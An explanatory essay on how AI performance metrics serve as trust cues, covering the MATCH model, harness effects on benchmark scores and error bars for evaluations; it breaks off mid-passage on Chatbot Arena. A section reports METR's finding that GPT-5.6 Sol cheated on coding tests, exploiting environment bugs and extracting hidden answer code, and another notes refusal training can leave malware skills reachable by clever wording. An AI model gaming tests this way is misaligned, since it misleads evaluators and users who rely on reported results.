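# Objective model performance and the metrics that communicate it as trust cues

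## The difference between performance, metrics and trust cues

A performance metric is a number that summarises how an artificial intelligence (AI) model did on a test. Developers use metrics to compare models, vendors print them in brochures, and buyers, regulators and users treat them as evidence of how far they can depend on a system. A metric is distinct from the objective performance it represents, which is how well the model does a stated task, on a stated population of cases, under stated conditions and scoring, whether or not anyone has measured it. A trustworthiness cue, or trust cue, is any information a person uses to judge how far a system deserves trust. A metric becomes a trust cue when someone deciding whether to use the system reads it that way.

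### A clinic and a classifier

Doctors at a hypothetical clinic are considering buying a classifier, a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. This one sorts photographs of skin lesions into melanomas, a dangerous form of skin cancer, and harmless moles. The vendor advertises it as "90% accurate", a figure its engineers obtained honestly by running the classifier on 200 photographs with known diagnoses, 100 of melanomas and 100 of harmless moles. The engineers had kept these photographs, called a test set, out of the training data, the examples from which the model learned. Developers hold back a test set because a model can do very well on the cases it was trained on and badly on new ones.

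| | Classifier's answer: melanoma | Classifier's answer: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Harmless moles | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier got right. It correctly classified 85 melanomas and 95 other cases out of 200, so its accuracy was 90%. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of actual melanomas that it flagged. It flagged 85 of 100, so its recall was 85%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were actually melanomas. It flagged 90 cases, of which 85 were melanomas, so its precision was about 94%.

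The vendor could truthfully print 85%, 90% or 94%. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors, so it doesn't show that 15 of the 20 mistakes were missed cancers. A rival classifier that flagged 95 of the melanomas and cleared only 85 of the moles would have the same accuracy but miss a third as many cancers.

The doctors most want to know how often the classifier will be right about the people who come to their clinic next year, when their own staff take the photographs with their own camera. That is its objective performance at the clinic. It may be better than 90% or a good deal worse, but no one has measured it. The 90% figure describes only the vendor's 200 test photographs. What a doctor believes after reading the brochure is separate from both. She may expect nine right answers in ten, or she may take "90% accurate" to mean that the program finds nine melanomas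 in ten, which is false even of the test set.

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. If the clinic replaces its camera, the classifier may do worse there, but the brochure will still carry the same figure. If the vendor repeats the test on 200 other photographs, the figure may well shift by a few points even though the classifier has not changed. If a respected colleague tells the doctor that he has given up on such programs, her belief changes while the classifier and its score stay the same. A poor estimate requires a better test, but a doctor who misreads a sound estimate needs a better explanation of it, not more testing.

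### The MATCH model

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) distinguishes a model's performance from the metrics that communicate it. Most discussion of trustworthy AI at the time dealt with the properties a system should have, such as accuracy, fairness and security. Liao and Sundar asked how users learn about these properties. They proposed a conceptual model called MATCH, whose letters stand for the AI model's attributes (M), the affordances (A) through which a system conveys trustworthiness cues (T and C), and the heuristics (H) that people apply to those cues.

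A user's trust ought to depend on the model's attributes, which Liao and Sundar group into ability (what the model can do), benevolence of intention (what its makers built it for) and integrity of process (whether it reaches its outputs in an appropriate way). Ability includes overall performance, whether the model performs equally well for different demographic groups, whether it still performs well when the data change, and whether it can improve with a user's input. Liao and Sundar treat objective performance as an attribute of the model, and performance metrics as cues that approximate that attribute, for instance by calculation on test data, and communicate it.

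A metric can approximate performance well but communicate it poorly. A score from 20,000 well-chosen photographs would approximate the classifier's performance far better than a score from 200, but a doctor could still mistake it for the share of cancers found. Liao and Sundar also do not specify which patients or conditions "objective" performance covers, and performance that changes with the clinic's camera is not obviously a property of the model alone.

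In psychology and interface design, an affordance is a property of an object that suggests what a person can do with it. In MATCH, affordances are the features of a system that carry cues. They include the AI's own output. A dermatologist who examines a lesion and sees the classifier label it correctly learns something about the classifier's ability. They also include transparency features, such as documentation, explanations of single outputs, and metrics like the 90%. Interaction features count too, from the settings a user can adjust to the look of the screen. Some of these cues influence people even though they have no bearing on the model's quality. Liao and Sundar cite a survey in which B. J. Fogg asked 2,500 people how they judged websites, and the respondents mentioned design most often.

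The last part of the model is the person who sees the cue, who may process it systematically, by examining what it shows, or heuristically, by a rule of thumb such as following an authority's opinion. People tend to use rules of thumb when they lack the motivation or ability to examine a cue carefully. Liao and Sundar illustrate this with an imaginary app, HealthChecker, which suggests diagnoses to patients and forwards them to the patients' doctors. They judge that the doctor can assess the suggested diagnoses and the patient cannot, but that neither is proficient with performance metrics. They therefore give metrics a moderate chance of producing well-calibrated trust in either person, and advise the app's makers to show which range of values is acceptable. These ratings are reasoned guesses from earlier literature, and Liao and Sundar recommend that designers check them by having real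 users think aloud. Their guess about the doctor is plausible and matters for clinical use, because a doctor can be skilled at diagnosing melanoma without knowing how to interpret a test score.

Liao and Sundar had two reasons for separating trustworthiness from its communication. The first is that claims about a model can be deceptive. A vendor can print "90% accurate" on an untested classifier, and doctors may trust it more though it is no better. A regulator who wants to stop this has to be able to treat the claim and the model separately. The second is that honest developers can also fail. If they think only about making a model trustworthy, they may assume ideal users, who assess its quality perfectly from whatever information they have. Experiments had already shown that technically sound explanations of a model's outputs could still lead people to rely on the model too much. Liao and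 Sundar therefore treat transparency as a basis for users' judgments, and deny that it makes a system trustworthy.

European law makes a similar division. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and separately requires their instructions for use to state the accuracy levels and relevant metrics. A provider could meet either duty without meeting the other. According to the online text in *AI Act Documents*, the article applies to one group of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to another from 2 August 2028.

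Other researchers have since used MATCH. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that gives voting advice, lists applications of it in healthcare, education and public services, and *Ties of Trust* (2025) mentions its use in examining how online communities shape software developers' trust in AI tools. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the same distinction in other terms. They separate a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness a person perceives, with cues linking the two. Their account follows psychological theories about how people judge one another's hidden traits.

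### Earlier work on trust in automation

MATCH builds most directly on *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose examples are autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. The review begins with cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the potential benefits of automation.

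Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it. Trust is well calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities. Overtrust, which exceeds those capabilities, leads to misuse, and distrust, which falls short of them, leads to disuse. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, which may mean less trust.

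They also describe three bases of trust. Performance covers what the automation does, including its current and past operation, reliability and predictability. Process covers how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose covers why its designers built it and whether people use it as intended. These bases correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence, which Mayer and colleagues identified in 1995 as the grounds of trust between people, and Liao and Sundar's three groups of attributes are based on them.

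The two papers use the word "performance" differently. For Lee and See, it is a kind of information on which trust rests, and a plant operator can gather much of it by watching a controller at work. They add that direct observation is often impractical or impossible, in which case the operator usually monitors the automation through a display. Liao and Sundar build this indirect access into their framework, where performance is a property of the AI model and users learn about it only through cues. Their framework suits the clinic better because, on the day of purchase, the doctors have never watched the classifier work and the brochure is nearly all they have.

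### Warranted trust

Liao and Sundar also drew on *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021). In this account, a person always trusts a model to do something specific, such as identify melanoma correctly or keep patients' photographs private. The paper calls this a contract. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if something else does, such as a well-made interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, because a large budget pays for both. But a user whose trust comes from the interface would trust the product just as much if someone made the model worse without telling them.

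Jacovi and colleagues turn this idea into an experimental protocol. Researchers measure how far people trust a model, then handicap the model or improve its predictions, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Suppose the vendor replaces the clinic's classifier with one that finds only 60 of the 100 melanomas in the test set and still clears 95 of the moles. If the vendor reprints the brochure, the advertised accuracy falls to 77.5%, and a doctor who relies on that figure will trust the new version less, so performance has affected her trust through the metric. If the vendor keeps the old brochure, her trust stays the same and is unwarranted, however carefully she read it. Liao and Sundar apply the idea to cues, and call a cue warranted if it is truthful, relevant and leads to well-calibrated judgments.

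*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be at the right level and still be unwarranted. A doctor who trusts a good classifier because its app looks attractive may, by luck, trust it exactly as much as its performance justifies. Jacovi and colleagues allow for such cases and consider them dangerous, because the cue she relies on may be missing or misleading in the next situation.

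They also doubt that people who trust a model to be correct are trusting its overall accuracy. Their example is a credit-scoring model that is right half the time, no better than chance, but is right more often about some groups of applicants than others. Users who learn this pattern have reason to trust some of its outputs, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. On this view, trust in correctness depends on whether a user can tell which cases the model gets right, and a single figure of 90% does not help the doctors do that.

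Jacovi and colleagues argue that people who trust a model because of its test results are essentially trusting the evaluation. The clinic's doctors would have to assume that the 200 diagnoses are correct, that the photographs are representative of their own patients, that the mix of cases will not change much over time, and that a good score means the classifier can do what they need. They cannot check any of this from the words "90% accurate".

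## What a model's objective performance is

A model's objective performance is the average score it would earn on a target population, meaning all the cases on which someone intends to use it, when it runs in a particular harness at a particular time. A harness is the software around a model, including its prompts, tools, memory and limits. The target population generally includes cases that nobody has seen yet, such as most of the patients the clinic's doctors will see next year.

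### Performance as an expected score

Statisticians call an average of this kind an expected value and write it with the letter E:

$$\text{performance} = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_t}\left[\,s(f_h(X),\,Y)\,\right]$$

Here $X$ is a case, such as a photograph of a lesion, and $Y$ is the correct answer, such as the true diagnosis. The model is $f$, the harness is $h$, and $f_h(X)$ is the model's answer when it runs in that harness. The scoring rule $s$ compares this answer with the correct one and returns a number. $P_t$ is the target population at time $t$. Common kinds of case count for more in the average than rare ones. A language model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so its average also runs over repeated attempts.

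If the scoring rule awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula gives accuracy. Suppose that wherever doctors use them, the vendor's classifier finds 85% of melanomas and clears 95% of harmless moles, as it did in its test, and the rival finds 95% and clears 85%. The doctors might prefer a second scoring rule, which subtracts 10 points for a missed melanoma and 1 for a false alarm. The table gives the scores under both rules for a population in which half the lesions are melanomas, as in the vendor's test, and for a clinic where 1 in 20 is.

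| | Accuracy, half melanomas | Average penalty, half melanomas | Accuracy, 1 in 20 | Average penalty, 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's classifier | 90% | 0.78 | 94.5% | 0.12 |
| Rival | 90% | 0.33 | 85.5% | 0.17 |

On the even mix, the rival's penalty is much lower. At the clinic, the vendor's classifier does better on both measures, although neither program has changed.

Recall also fits the formula if the population consists only of melanomas. Precision is unusual because its population is the lesions that the classifier itself flags, so changing the classifier also changes which cases go into the average.

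Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the same formula with errors in place of scores. They call the result the expected error, the average error a model would make if researchers could observe an unlimited number of cases. A benchmark reports what they call the empirical error, an average over the finite set of cases in the test. This average can estimate the expected error under suitable sampling conditions. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) uses a game to distinguish the two quantities. The actual score depends on the predictor and the distribution of cases, and a player called Evelyn has to estimate it from a sample.

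In Freiesleben and Zezulka's formula, the population is the one the test cases came from, but a buyer cares about the population on which she will use the model, which may be different. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) therefore has the evaluator specify a target distribution, which sets how much each level of difficulty should count, and defines a model's target score under it. A benchmark full of easy questions may misstate the gap between two models for someone whose questions are mostly hard. The paper proves an upper limit on this error, and the limit rises with the mismatch between the benchmark's mix of difficulty and the target mix.

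An evaluator can also choose a very narrow population. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems that businesses use, measures the performance of one fully specified system on a locked bank of tasks. The score covers every task in the bank, so it is a census and has no sampling error, but it supports no claim about other tasks. When the protocol ranks systems, it treats the bank as one of many that the same process could have produced, which widens the population.

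### Performance and capability

A model's performance is what it does under stated conditions, while its capability is what it could do under suitable ones. If developers train a chatbot to refuse requests for malware, its performance at writing malware falls to nearly zero. It may still write malware competently when someone words the request cleverly, because the training made it attempt the task less often without removing the skill. A company choosing a customer service chatbot mostly needs to know its performance, but a regulator worried about misuse needs to know its capability, since a determined attacker will search for the conditions that bring it out.

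A simple definition is that a model has a capability if it performs the task reliably in at least one harness. In the formula, the evaluator keeps the population and the scoring rule fixed and looks for the harness with the highest expected score. One good score in a fair harness can therefore establish that a model is able to do a task. To conclude from a bad score that the model cannot do it, the evaluator has to argue that no other prompt, tool or setting would have helped.

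The simple definition is too broad. If a prompt contained the answers, any model that can copy text would get a perfect score. A model can also score well by doing a different task that happens to yield the same answers. Suppose dermatologists placed a ruler beside every lesion that worried them before photographing it, and the classifier learned to flag rulers. It would be accurate on those photographs without being able to recognise melanoma. An evaluator could detect this by cropping out the ruler in one test and replacing the melanoma with a harmless mole in another. A classifier that responds to the lesion should change its answer only in the second case.

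Philosophers have handled such cases using an old analysis of human ability, on which a person can do something if she would succeed if she tried. Applied to models, this means that a model has a capability if, in some harness, it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. An output counts as an attempt if it changes with the features that matter to the task and stays the same when irrelevant ones change, so the model need not have intentions. This condition is hard to apply because an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a reworded question differs enough from one in the training data to rule out memorisation, and behaviour alone may fit several explanations.

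*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) uses a plainer definition, in which a capability is a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test cases. A single failure does not count against the model, because the wording may have been ambiguous or the marking software may have misread the answer. This definition is sensible for developers deciding what training data to add. But a harness that handicaps a model on every case would also produce a stable pattern of failure, which an evaluator could mistake for a missing capability.

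### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number human players needed, rather than measuring the share of games solved. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

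OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning retained and with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, and it recommends that evaluators use the settings of its own products. Still, the score nearly tripled without retraining, which is good evidence that much of the failure came from the harness.

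In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published results for GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

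| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures that drew attention, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in effort as well as harness. The gap between harnesses is about 36 points when both use maximum effort and about 80 when both use low effort. Effort hardly affects scores in the Provider Adapter harness but greatly affects them in the Standard one, where low effort did worse than none. Adding a fixed number of points therefore can't convert one harness's scores into the other's.

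ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The second column is therefore more relevant to a company that will run Astra with those features. Both columns report performance, but the second is better evidence of capability because the harness preserves Astra's own earlier reasoning rather than a solution from outside. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run code, and advises readers to treat those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

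Score comparisons are misleading when the models used different harnesses and nobody mentions it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that coverage of the launch, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

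Readers can make the same mistake with leaderboards of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, points out that each row gives the score of a whole configuration, which includes the base model, its prompts, tools, stopping rule and budget, and even the mechanism that marks its work. A claim about the model alone would need a wider design, such as one that tests each model in several harnesses and each harness with several models.

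### Three ways to count cheating

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had a problem with the scoring rule when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model's expected success rate is 50%. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculated Sol's horizon by giving it more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The horizon is derived from average scores but is not itself an average score.

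Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). The estimate rose to more than 270 hours when METR counted those attempts as successes, and to 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded them.

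All three figures describe the same model in the same harness. Marking a cheat as a success instead of a failure changes the scoring rule, while discarding it changes the set of runs being scored. Discarding cheats left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. This rule comes closest to measuring capability, meaning how often Sol succeeds when it makes a real attempt, but the enormous interval indicates that these runs provide little evidence about that rate.

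Someone who wants software written within the rules of the job has good reason to count cheating as failure, and so to prefer the 11.3-hour figure. But METR does not consider any of the figures robust, and 270 hours is well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. Even after someone chooses a scoring rule, the available tasks may not be enough to measure the model's performance. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If so, even the 11.3-hour figure depends on the conditions of this test. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

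Scoring rules affect results even when no model cheats. Huang compares two sets of marks for agents built on models from 2024 and early 2025. Human experts gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the highest marks, while a language model acting as judge gave GPT-4o the highest. On another benchmark, scores rose by 17.7 to 20.4 points when one success in four attempts was enough.

### One classifier and two groups of patients

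Schlicker and colleagues give an example of how performance depends on the population. A classifier identifies melanoma with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, both want at least 90% accuracy, the classifier meets that standard only for the person with light skin.

The model's overall accuracy depends on who comes to the clinic. If four in five patients have light skin, it is 92%, and if half do, it is 87.5%. A brochure for the first clinic could accurately list 92%, but the model would still be 80% accurate for patients with dark skin.

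Skin colour is only one way to divide patients. The same person may also be over sixty and have a lesion on the sole of her foot, and the classifier has an accuracy for each of those groups and for every combination of them. She can use the formula to calculate accuracy for any group, but not to decide which group to use. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. Patients in a narrower group usually resemble her more closely, but an evaluator will have fewer cases from which to estimate the classifier's accuracy for that group.

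### Whether "objective" is an empty word

A sceptic could object that the word "objective" doesn't describe anything in these examples. Astra has two scores, Sol has three time horizons, and the skin classifier has a separate accuracy for each group of patients. If there is no single true number, an evaluator who reports a model's "objective performance" is presenting her own choices as a fact about the model.

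A model has no single performance number, because its expected score depends on the task, the population, the conditions and the scoring. Once someone has fixed these, the expected score is a fact. Fuel consumption is similar. A car burns more in a city than on a motorway and more with a full load, but how much it burns on a specified route, at a specified speed and with a specified load does not depend on the manufacturer's opinion. Performance is objective in the sense that, once people have chosen what to measure, the answer does not depend on what anyone believes.

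On this view, performance is a relation between a model and everything else in the formula, whereas Liao and Sundar treat it as an attribute of the model. The claim that a classifier is "90% accurate" is therefore incomplete without the cases and conditions to which it applies.

The sceptic's worry is still partly justified. "The patients who come next year" does not specify an exact mix of cases, so the clinic may have to settle for a range of expected scores. Pathologists also sometimes disagree about whether a borderline lesion is a melanoma, and for those lesions the evaluator needs a rule for deciding the correct answer, $Y$. A vendor can also choose the question that makes its product look best. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* proposes that an evaluator who knows nothing about the intended use should give equal weight to every level of difficulty, so as not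 to favour any. That is a reasonable default for comparing models in general, but it would not measure how well a model performs at a clinic that sees mostly easy cases.

### Whether the performance is good enough

A doctor cannot decide whether to use the classifier from a performance figure alone, even a complete and correct one. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish a system's characteristics from its actual trustworthiness. Characteristics are facts about the system that are the same for everyone, such as its accuracy on a particular set of data. Actual trustworthiness is the degree to which those facts meet a particular person's standards for a given task at a given time. A novice who wants a system that would do better than she would might accept 85% accuracy, while an expert who wants the same might require 95%. A system with 90% accuracy would then be good enough for the novice but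 not for the expert, and both judgments would be correct.

They describe system characteristics as free of context, which fits badly with another of their examples. A virus-detection program becomes less accurate as a virus mutates, and they count this as a change in the system's characteristics, even though the program's code may not have changed. In the formula, the population $P_t$ has changed while the model has stayed the same.

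People's standards can also change. A doctor whose own diagnoses improve may expect more of the classifier, and one who learns how the metrics differ may judge it by the share of harmless moles it clears instead of by its accuracy. Because actual trustworthiness is relative to standards, it rises when people lower them. Schlicker and colleagues think lowering standards can be useful when someone expects a machine to be nearly perfect. But a vendor could also make its classifier more trustworthy, in their sense, by persuading doctors to expect less, even if it still missed as many melanomas as before.

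## Test scores as estimates from a sample

A test on a limited set of cases can only estimate a model's expected score. Part of the error comes from which cases the test happens to contain, and statisticians can estimate the likely size of that part with simple formulas. Ordinary error bars don't include the further error that developers can add when they choose which score to publish or tune their models against the same test for years.

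### The clinic's interval

The vendor's classifier was right about 180 of 200 photographs. The standard error describes how much such a score typically varies from one set of 200 to another. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the share of right answers and $n$ is the number of cases. The standard error is therefore about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from roughly 86% to 94%. If many evaluators each collected 200 fresh photographs and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true expected score.

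An evaluator needs four times as many cases to halve the standard error. With 20,000 photographs, the interval for accuracy would run from 89.6% to 90.4%. The classifier's recall of 85% is less certain than its accuracy because it was measured on only 100 melanomas. The interval for recall runs from about 78% to 92%, so a doctor who worries mostly about missed cancers has weaker evidence than they might infer from the accuracy figure.

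The formula assumes the engineers picked their photographs independently and at random from the population of interest. If the vendor's photographs came from a different kind of patient, the interval could miss the clinic's true figure, and a larger test of the same kind would only narrow it around the wrong value.

The test cases may also not be independent. Suppose the vendor photographed 40 lesions five times each, and the classifier always got all five photographs of a lesion right or all five wrong. It would still score 180 out of 200, but only 40 of its results would be independent, 36 of them correct. The standard error would be 4.7 percentage points, and the interval would run from about 81% to 99%.

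Many language model tests contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and MGSM translates the same mathematics problems into many languages. Miller's corrected formula adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group, and these terms are large when a model tends to get both right or both wrong. Using Anthropic's models, he found that the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

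A comparison between two models can be more precise than either score if both are tested on the same questions. Suppose the vendor's next version gets 184 of the same 200 photographs right. If a doctor treats the two results as separate tests, the 2-point gap has a standard error of 2.9 points. But suppose the doctor compares the results photograph by photograph and finds six that only the new version got right and two that only the old one did. The standard error is then 1.4 points, because photographs that are easy or hard for both versions no longer add noise. Even so, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 4.8, so the new version may be no better. Miller estimates, under assumptions he considers reasonable, that a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time.

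### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The classifier always gives the same answer for the same photograph, so its accuracy on the vendor's 200 photographs is exactly 90% and needs no error bar. The interval from 86% to 94% estimates its accuracy on the wider population that those photographs represent.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy for language models. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a benchmark's own fixed questions. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the benchmark. The two may have the same best estimate, but their error bars differ.

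Language models vary from run to run, so even benchmark accuracy is uncertain after a single run. Miller splits the score on question $i$ into $x_i$, the model's average score on that question, and a random part that changes with each attempt. If the evaluator asks each of $n$ questions $K$ times, the squared standard errors are

$$SE^2_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{W}{nK}, \qquad SE^2_{\text{generalized}} = \frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nK}$$

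where $W$ is the average variance between attempts at the same question and $B$ is the variance of $x_i$ between questions. More attempts reduce only the terms with $W$. To reduce the term with $B$, the evaluator needs more questions.

Miller works through a case in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so $B$ is 1/12 and $W$ is 1/6. A test of 200 such questions would have the following standard errors.

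| Attempts per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 2.1 points |

After 100 attempts, the evaluator knows very precisely how the model does on these 200 questions, but she knows little more about how it would do on similar questions than she did after ten attempts.

Lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, can reduce run-to-run variation, but it also changes the conditions under which the model is measured. Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. In one of his examples, which uses true-or-false questions, the model at a temperature of zero always gets right the questions it had usually gotten right, and the expected score rises from 67% to 75%.

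Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (which covers several languages). According to *New Report*, NIST's overview of the study, intervals for generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond were wider than intervals for benchmark accuracy. Two models could therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions without evidence that they would differ on similar ones.

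The study also criticizes a common shortcut, in which evaluators divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation from question selection. Readers cannot tell whether an error bar is right unless the evaluator states which of the two accuracies it applies to.

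### How a mixed model separates difficulty from inconsistency

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other sciences that few AI evaluators use. These are statistical models of the test results, separate from the AI models that take the test. A simple one has the form

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = a_m - d_i, \qquad d_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

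where $p_{mi}$ is the probability that AI model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly, $a_m$ is the model's ability and $d_i$ is the question's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance on a question of average difficulty ($d_i = 0$), a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 2, and a 98% chance on one of difficulty −2.

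The evaluator puts every question to every AI model several times and records each answer as right or wrong. She assumes that the questions' difficulties follow a bell curve with an unknown spread $\sigma$. Software then searches for the AI models' abilities, the difficulties and the spread that best fit the recorded answers. The statistical model is called "mixed" because it treats each ability as a fixed quantity and each difficulty as a random draw from the bell curve.

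Repeated attempts at each question allow the software to distinguish hard questions from inconsistent answers. Imagine two tests of ten questions on which a language model averages 80%. On one test, it always gets the same eight questions right, so all the variation is between questions. On the other, it has an 80% chance of getting each question right, so all the variation is between attempts at the same question. A single run of each test could produce identical results, but the difference would be obvious after five runs.

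Finally, the evaluator estimates generalized accuracy by averaging the probability of success over the whole bell curve, including difficulties that no question in the test has.

NIST gives a real example of the difference. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard: Penguins in a Table, which has word problems about small tables of data, and Formal Fallacies, which has questions about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each Formal Fallacies question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. This might matter to a company that sends the same kind of query every day, since repeating a query and taking the majority answer can help only when the model is inconsistent.

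The estimated difficulties also help evaluators inspect the benchmark. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels predicted the models' results only weakly. Humans and language models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be wrong.

When its assumptions hold, a mixed model gives estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a similar gain in a comparison of the factual correctness of reviews by GPT-5.2 and by the top-rated human reviewer of each scientific paper. Averaging results by paper gave a p-value of 0.046, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 4.6% of the time if the reviewers were equally correct. A mixed model that used every individual review comment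 gave a p-value below 0.001. Models of this family can also save money by reducing the number of attempts needed per task. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a related model that used five attempts per task closely matched results from 80.

This precision comes partly from the assumptions. A benchmark with mostly very easy and very hard questions would not fit a bell curve, so a narrow interval that assumes a bell curve could be misleading. Evaluators can check the fit, and Keller and colleagues ask them to disclose their assumptions.

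### Choosing the best of several scores

A vendor's engineers usually build several versions of a classifier and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose they build 20, each of which would correctly classify about 80% of an unlimited supply of similar photographs, and test them all on the same 200. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above 80%, or about 85%. The vendor can therefore advertise a figure five points too high without anyone cheating. If the engineers tested the winner on 200 new photographs, they should expect it to score 80%.

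The exaggeration grows with the number of versions and shrinks with the size of the test. With 100 versions, the best would score about 87% on average. With 20 versions and 2,000 photographs, it would average a little under 82%. Real versions of one model usually share many of their errors, which also reduces the exaggeration. If some versions are better than others, part of the top scorer's lead is real.

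In 2025, researchers and the operators of Chatbot Arena disagreed about how much this kind of selection had distorted a prominent leaderboard. Visitors to the Arena type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

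where $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the models' strengths. The site then rescales the strengths to resemble Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of its contests, and one with an 11-point lead wins about 52%.

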